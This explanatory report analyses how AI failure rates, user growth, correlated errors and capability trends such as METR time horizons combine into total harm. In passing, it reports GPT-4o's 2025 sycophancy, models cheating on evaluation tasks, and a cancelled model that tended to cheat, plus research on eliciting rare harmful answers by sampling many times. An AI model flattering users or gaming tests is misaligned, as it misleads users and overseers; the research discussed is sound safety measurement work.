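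The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This is plausible if the developer samples last month's conversations and people keep asking similar things, but attackers change their questions when the old ones stop working, and users find new uses for a better model. The researchers also never forecast more than about three factors of ten ahead, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six.

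### Better estimates since 2025

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a way to make test queries more realistic. The developer takes the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. Reviewers count the bad replies, and the developer states the expected failure rate before release, then compares it with what users encounter. Agents are harder to test this way because their conversations depend on outside files and websites, which the developer has to reconstruct.

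Replaying conversations still can't reveal a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the risk of such failures by altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers. They sample from the copy and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. About 500 samples are enough to measure a one-in-10,000 chance of harm. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

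Angell and colleagues also criticised the earlier forecasts for relying on "hand-crafted proxies", such as the chance of one exact sentence, and had a trained judge model rate whole answers instead. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. An ordinary user who asks either model once will nearly always get a refusal, but someone who uses a script to ask thousands of times might get a harmful answer. Harmless rewording could also change the odds by several factors of ten, so a rate measured for one phrasing may be badly wrong for another.

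Newer commercial models have rare failures too. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, a fairly mild failure that wastes computing power. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one query in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and one in ten of those produces a longer one still, then one query in 1,000 produces the longest answers. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they used artificial strings of text as queries and warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Developers can therefore use realistic queries or measure very rare events, but doing both at once is still difficult.

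*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast from a small sample. These agents may still fail often, but their developers can decide before release whether the risk is acceptable.

### Users in distress

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can measure some rates directly. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied the two figures to get 1.2 million people a week. It did the same with the 0.07% rate for possible signs of psychosis or mania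 and got 560,000. Both calculations are correct, but adding the results would count some people twice, since one person can show signs of both.

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, the numbers would now be 1.8 million and 840,000. These figures are projections, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

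These figures measure exposure. Any large population includes suicidal people, and some of them will type their thoughts into whatever they use every day, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused those thoughts. To estimate the harm it causes, one would also need to know how often it responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. If 1% of the 1.2 million people get a bad response and 1% of those are harmed by it, that makes 120 people harmed a week. If the shares are 5% and 10%, the number is 6,000. One would then have to subtract the people whom a good response helped. Lawsuits over deaths try to prove causation in individual cases.

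OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced by 65% the share of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI had deliberately chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary ones. Multiplying it by 1.2 million, to get 108,000 bad responses a week, would therefore be a mistake. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

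The 0.15% is hard to measure because a search for rare conversations also brings in false alarms. OpenAI uses a medical example like this one to explain why. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, the test will flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. A stricter search would bring in fewer false alarms but miss more people who are in danger.

### When use grows faster than systems improve

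If use quadruples while the failure rate halves, the number of failures doubles. A company can truthfully announce that its product is twice as safe even though it harms twice as many people. To keep the number of failures constant, the company would have to cut the failure rate by three quarters.

*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly ChatGPT user numbers that OpenAI has disclosed, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. If each person's use had stayed the same, the failure rate would have had to fall by 92% over that period to keep the number of failures from rising.

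Since October 2025, improvement may have outpaced growth in use. Weekly users rose by half, from 800 million. If OpenAI's 65% cut in the rate of substandard responses in conversations about suicide has lasted, the number of such responses should have fallen by nearly half (1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.53). But if each person also sends twice as many messages, the number would be slightly higher than it was in October. People do seem to be using AI more often. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

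ChatGPT's competitors are also very widely used. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, an article from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that Google's Gemini app has about a billion users a month and that Meta's assistant had passed a billion in 2025. Monthly figures include people who open an app once and don't return, so they are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figures. Adding up the companies' totals would double-count the many people who use more than one chatbot.

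User numbers are also becoming a worse guide to how much work AI systems do. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, and by December it had made them available to everyone on its $20-a-month plan. A dot, which Mediasat describes as always on, monitors a person's email and calendar, acts without being asked and browses the web on its own remote computer. With permission it can sign in to accounts, and in the US it can make purchases if the user confirms each payment. Someone who used to ask a chatbot three questions a day may now have an agent that takes hundreds of steps for them, some with effects outside the conversation.

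Growth in computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much failures could multiply. In a November 2026 study for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. Over the year to mid-2026, that capacity grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If agents used all the new capacity for tasks like the old ones, the failure rate per task would have to fall by 78% in a year to keep the total number of failures level.

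The gap between the two growth figures comes mostly from newer Nvidia chips. An agent carries a long record of its past actions, and the newer chips are much better at handling such records for many agents at once. The Russian site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). With 90% probability, capacity grew by a factor between 4.2 and 5.1. This estimate is theoretical, and in a test with a real model the leading chip reached about half of its calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips will improve less than the last one did.

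The extra capacity will probably be used. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Stewart cites an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. Cheap models are usually less capable, so with that many agents the failure rate per task might also be higher.

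### One fault in many places

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the average number of failures, but it doesn't show whether they happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use their own software to check prescriptions, and each program has a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day. On an average day ten hospitals have a problem, and the number rarely rises above 20, because independent failures largely average out. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same program. The average is still ten, but on one day in 100 every hospital has the problem at once, and on the other days none do. Each hospital's breakdown also does more damage, because its neighbours have the same problem and can't cover for it.

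Most real systems are somewhere in between. If n systems each fail with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation of the number of failures is

**√(nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])**

For the 1,000 hospitals, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 if the programs fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to about 32, more than three times the average number of failures.

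In April 2025, a single update exposed many ChatGPT users to the same failure. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, on the 25th. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had reached about 500 million weekly users by the end of March, according to IT之家. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the 27th to limit the damage. On the 28th it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

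In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and people often reward agreement. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Millions more test queries would not have helped, because the fault was common. It was missed because nobody was measuring it and the users in the trial liked it.

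Competing models from several companies give less protection than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking among the wrong ones at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design had more errors in common. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, models' mistakes will become more alike as the models become more accurate.

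This matters especially when one model checks another's work. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 5% of tasks. If the two models' errors are independent and the checker misses 5% of the mistakes, 0.25% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake. If the models tend to fail on the same tasks and the checker misses half of the mistakes, 2.5% do, ten times as many.

Economists and computer scientists worried about this before chatbots became popular. They call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop over a large area, where a single disease can destroy all of it. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed two firms that are hiring, each of which can rank candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, so each firm has a reason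 to use it. Yet the two firms together may end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their staff. Firms that use the same ranking make the same mistakes, and the second firm to choose gets no new information about the remaining candidates. A candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranks low also loses the chance of a job at both firms.

### One fix for everyone

However, a company can correct a shared fault for everyone at once. OpenAI took about four days to undo the GPT-4o update. Retraining half a million doctors who shared a bad habit would take years, and some would never change. The 65% cut in substandard responses about suicide also reached ChatGPT's users through a central update. A company can also stop a faulty model before release. TVN24, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI called off the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference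 because the model strayed from instructions too often and tended to cheat.

This is a good argument when people notice a fault quickly and can repair the damage it does in the meantime. The GPT-4o fault was easy to notice because users were posting absurd examples of flattery online. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters came from a single setting, but it lasted eleven months because nobody noticed it. The number of failures before a fix is the failure rate multiplied by the uses per day and the days until someone acts. If a system has ten times as many users, the company therefore has to act ten times as fast to limit the harm to the same number of people.

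A central fix also can't reach copies that the developer no longer controls. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep running the faulty version or remove the correction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best of these open-weight models had the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. A central update can also spread a fault to everyone as quickly as a fix, which is how GPT-4o became sycophantic.

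### When the alternative is worse

Wide use can also reduce total harm if the system fails less often than what people would have used instead. The best evidence comes from driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

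If human drivers had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars would have 180 over the same distance, by the company's figure. If the cars drove four times as far, they would have 720, and newspapers could correctly report that robotaxi crashes had quadrupled. But human drivers would have 4,000 over that longer distance, so the number of crashes avoided would rise from 820 to 3,280.

Waymo made this comparison itself, and it covers only injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so the rule of three applies again. Even if no one had died over 270 million miles, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The average for all American driving is about 1.2, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that the cars have a lower death rate than average.

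Waymo's cars also share faults with one another. In November 2026, several of them drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

How much harm the cars prevent depends on which journeys they replace. A ride that replaces a drive by an average motorist makes an injury less likely, but one that replaces a train journey, or that the passenger would not otherwise have made, probably adds a little risk.

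## How fast systems improve, and whether risk keeps pace

Growth in use is easy to measure because a company can count its users. Capability has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one model to be twice as capable as another. Test scores don't solve this problem. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or 100% on an easy one. A test can compare models only while their scores fall between those extremes, and models now move through that range quickly.

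AI models covered almost the full range of scores on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. This reasoning test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. This is very fast progress, but the change of setup alone raised Astra's score by about 30 points, and the test can't show how much better than Astra the next model is.

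### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, avoids the ceiling by measuring how hard a task is in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates.
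3. Each model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic one, which one can write as

**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

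where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points would cross 99% at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliability.

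The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. METR timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a newly hired contractor two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

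A model can succeed consistently at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to three

METR's first study, published in March 2025, covered models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the study combined three sets of tasks because no single test was easy enough for the oldest model and hard enough for the newest. The shortest tasks took a person between one and 30 seconds. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

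In January 2026, METR revised the method and enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different doubling times depending on where the trend line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the speed-up. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although neither model had changed. METR considers the new suite an improvement, and the new doubling time is within the old estimate's margin of error.

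The margins of error became very wide once models could do most of the tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had human timings for only five of them. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under three hours to just over 12. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a range from five to 66.

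In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got the 11 and 270 hours already mentioned, depending on how it counted cheating, or about 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again found that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure.

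Any figure for the best models of late 2026 is therefore an extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of test scores to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

### Signs of acceleration

A steady doubling is already fast, but several measurements suggest that the rate has risen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine learning code in a few attempts.

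An index of this kind borrows a method from exam statistics. Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a sensitivity a for each mathematics question, such that the chance of a correct answer is

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were given different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests.

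Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted the later part. On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted poorly. The best fit was usually a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

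All three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying Anthropic's confidential data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on its internal index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true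 figure were 1.3 or 3, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from models assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the newest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

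Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right choice. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, found that the chart METR was able to publish also fits quite well with a milder reading, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic built the Mythos models and has since run at 1.63 times the old rate. The jump might not recur if it came from building a larger and more expensive class of model, a possibility that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised earlier. METR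 noted that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger.

The largest figure comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well 13 of its models predicted the next token in a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss because it describes a model after its first and longest stage of training:

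**L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ**

Here N is the number of tokens in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these pretraining loss data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

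The break in the trend is clear, but the cause might be temporary. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this view, the company was catching up with work it could have used earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI similarly attributes the drop mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

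Loss also leaves out much of what happens in later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

These results agree on the direction of the change but not its size, and averaging 1.9 and 7.1 would be meaningless because they are on unrelated scales. There is strong evidence of some acceleration in programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence that AI's own contribution will keep increasing the rate of improvement, since that claim relies heavily on one company's unpublished data.

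### Tidy tests and untidy work

Real work often has no clear instructions and nobody to say when it is finished. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. In March 2026 it asked people who maintain software projects to review code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. METR's *Notes* reports that they would have rejected roughly half of it.

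In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project works faster than a newcomer, but it expected a difference of only up to about tenfold. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

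OpenAI's data show much faster improvement at a 50% success rate than at 80%. Its *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures, using the middle of each time range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

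Two data points are very few for drawing a curve, but the result would explain how Naam and the people he criticises can both be right. Agents became much better at occasionally finishing long pieces of real work and only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. Their success rate also depended on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

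Another reply to the criticism is that messiness lowers models' scores, but they improve at a similar rate on messy tasks, according to emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If so, tidy tests overstate what models can do today but not how fast they are improving. Anthropic's figures for its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks are consistent with this. Claude succeeded at 76% of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

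### How forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If benchmark trends had badly exaggerated real progress, one would expect the optimists of 2025 to have been further off.

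Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year. Models had scored 94% by September.

Naam's objection about tidy tests applies to the mathematics score. It applies less to revenue, because customers were paying for help with their own work. Neither figure measures harm, so a forecaster could have predicted both correctly without knowing how much more dangerous the models had become. The record is also short, covering only eighteen months in which progress sped up. Forecasters who expect the past rate of progress to continue will underestimate progress in such a period and overestimate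 it after a slowdown.

Growth will slow at some point, because no physical quantity doubles forever. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that the trend sped up because companies rapidly raised their spending on reinforcement learning to match their spending on pretraining. Once the two were equal, the trend would return to its earlier rate, and the speed-up would have brought progress forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, also expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

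Past data can't show when growth will level off. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, and METR found that tiny differences in the measurements then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Its researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but they changed their minds several times during the study and were not confident. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker treats the straight line as a sensible default. Slower growth in computing power would flatten it, and a new design as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could make it steeper.

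The point at which improvement stops may not matter much for a particular danger. If models need two more doublings to cause some harm, a trend that stops after three would still get them there.

### Three ways that harm could grow

McCandlish wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. That is true if harm rises and falls with capability, but the two could be related in at least three ways.

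Harm might sometimes be proportional to capability. For example, if AI agents can complete tasks twice as long, a gang that uses them in place of paid staff may save twice as much labour and could run twice as many frauds for the same money.

Other harms appear only once a model crosses a threshold. Someone who completes 90% of the steps in an attack on a power grid has usually done little damage, because the damage depends on the last few steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the simulated network, which tested for this kind of threshold.

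Harm can also level off as systems improve. Once a scam email reads as if the victim's bank wrote it, better writing will fool few additional people. The number of potential victims also limits the harm.

The table compares the three in invented units of harm. The threshold is 40 hours, and the last column is 10h/(h + 1), where h is the time horizon in hours.

| Time horizon | Proportional harm | Threshold harm | Harm that levels off |
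|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 32 hours | 32 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 64 hours | 64 | 1,000 | 9.8 |

As the horizon doubles three times, from 4 to 32 hours, proportional harm rises eightfold, the harm that levels off rises by about a fifth, and the threshold harm stays at zero. Anyone who judged the threshold harm by its record would have called it safe right up to the last doubling. Most of the harm that levels off is already present at 4 hours, so slowing progress would do almost nothing to reduce it. Some harms shrink as systems improve. A more accurate face-recognition program, used on the same number of suspects, would lead to fewer wrongful arrests like Randal Quran Reid's.

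OpenAI's loss record is some evidence that abilities, at least, can arrive suddenly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that models with a loss of about 0.91 could reason usefully in writing, and that an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to produce answers to long-standing mathematical questions. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

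### Why a doubling in time horizon is not a doubling in danger

The time horizon is one of several scales for measuring the same progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but the capability score rose 17%, from 127 to 149, and the time horizon on METR's revised suite rose 24-fold, from about five minutes to about two hours. If danger kept pace with capability, o3 would have been no more dangerous than GPT-4o, 17% more dangerous or 24 times as dangerous, depending on the scale, and the measurements alone give no reason to prefer one of these answers.

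As a model's horizon grows, the added danger depends on how many more serious harms it can cause. Suppose there are ten such harms, requiring tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on up to 512. A model with a 16-hour horizon can cause five of them and one with a 32-hour horizon can cause six, so doubling the horizon adds 20%. Now suppose there are 100 harms, requiring tasks of 1, 2, 3 hours and so on up to 100. The same doubling raises the number the model can cause from 16 to 32. The danger doubles only in the second case, and only if the harms are equally bad. Nobody has listed real harms with the hours each requires, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

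The horizon also depends on the field. METR's tasks are mostly about software. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### When would a model reach a 40-hour task?

For a threshold harm, the useful calculation is how long it will take models to get there. Suppose a harm requires 40-hour tasks and the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The number of doublings needed is

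**log₂(40/16) ≈ 1.32**

With a doubling every four months, the horizon reaches 40 hours in about five months. With METR's original seven-month doubling, it takes about nine.

But the danger starts before the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours. Suppose a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, about what METR's chart gave for Mythos Preview. In METR's formula, this makes β equal to 1, and the model already has a 29% chance of completing a typical 40-hour task. An attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, since GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying would not have helped with those.

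An attacker whom the police will catch after one failure needs a more reliable model. To have an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task, a model would need a 50% horizon of 160 hours. That is 3.3 doublings away, or about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. A model can therefore be dangerous in the hands of someone who can try again after failing long before it is useful to an attacker who has only one attempt.

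The starting point is at least as uncertain as the speed of improvement. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was five to 66 hours. If the true horizon of such a model were five hours, it would need three doublings to reach the 40-hour threshold, which would take a year at one doubling every four months. If it were 66 hours, the model would already have passed the threshold.

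## How long safeguards, laws and adoption take

If models will be able to complete 40-hour tasks five months from now, the danger depends partly on what people can do to prepare before then. A company can add a filter to its chatbot in a few days, but a legislature may need years to pass a law. The response delay is the time between when a new capability appears and when safeguards or laws for it take effect.

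When protections take a long time to put in place, rapid improvement in AI is itself a source of risk, because people design them for the systems that exist when they start work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force only in August 2024.

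### Growth during the delay

If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, then during the delay it grows by a factor of

**2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

The table uses two doubling times for the time horizon: seven months, which was METR's original estimate, and four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

| Response delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
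|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

These figures describe growth in a test measure, not in harm. A two-year-old rule about scam emails might still work well, but the people who wrote one about power grids might never have considered an attack that newer models make possible.

In the formula, growth depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. With a 24-month delay and a four-month doubling time, halving either the delay or the speed of improvement would cut the growth from 64-fold to eightfold. People who agree that protections are falling behind can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up institutions or slow the improvement of models.

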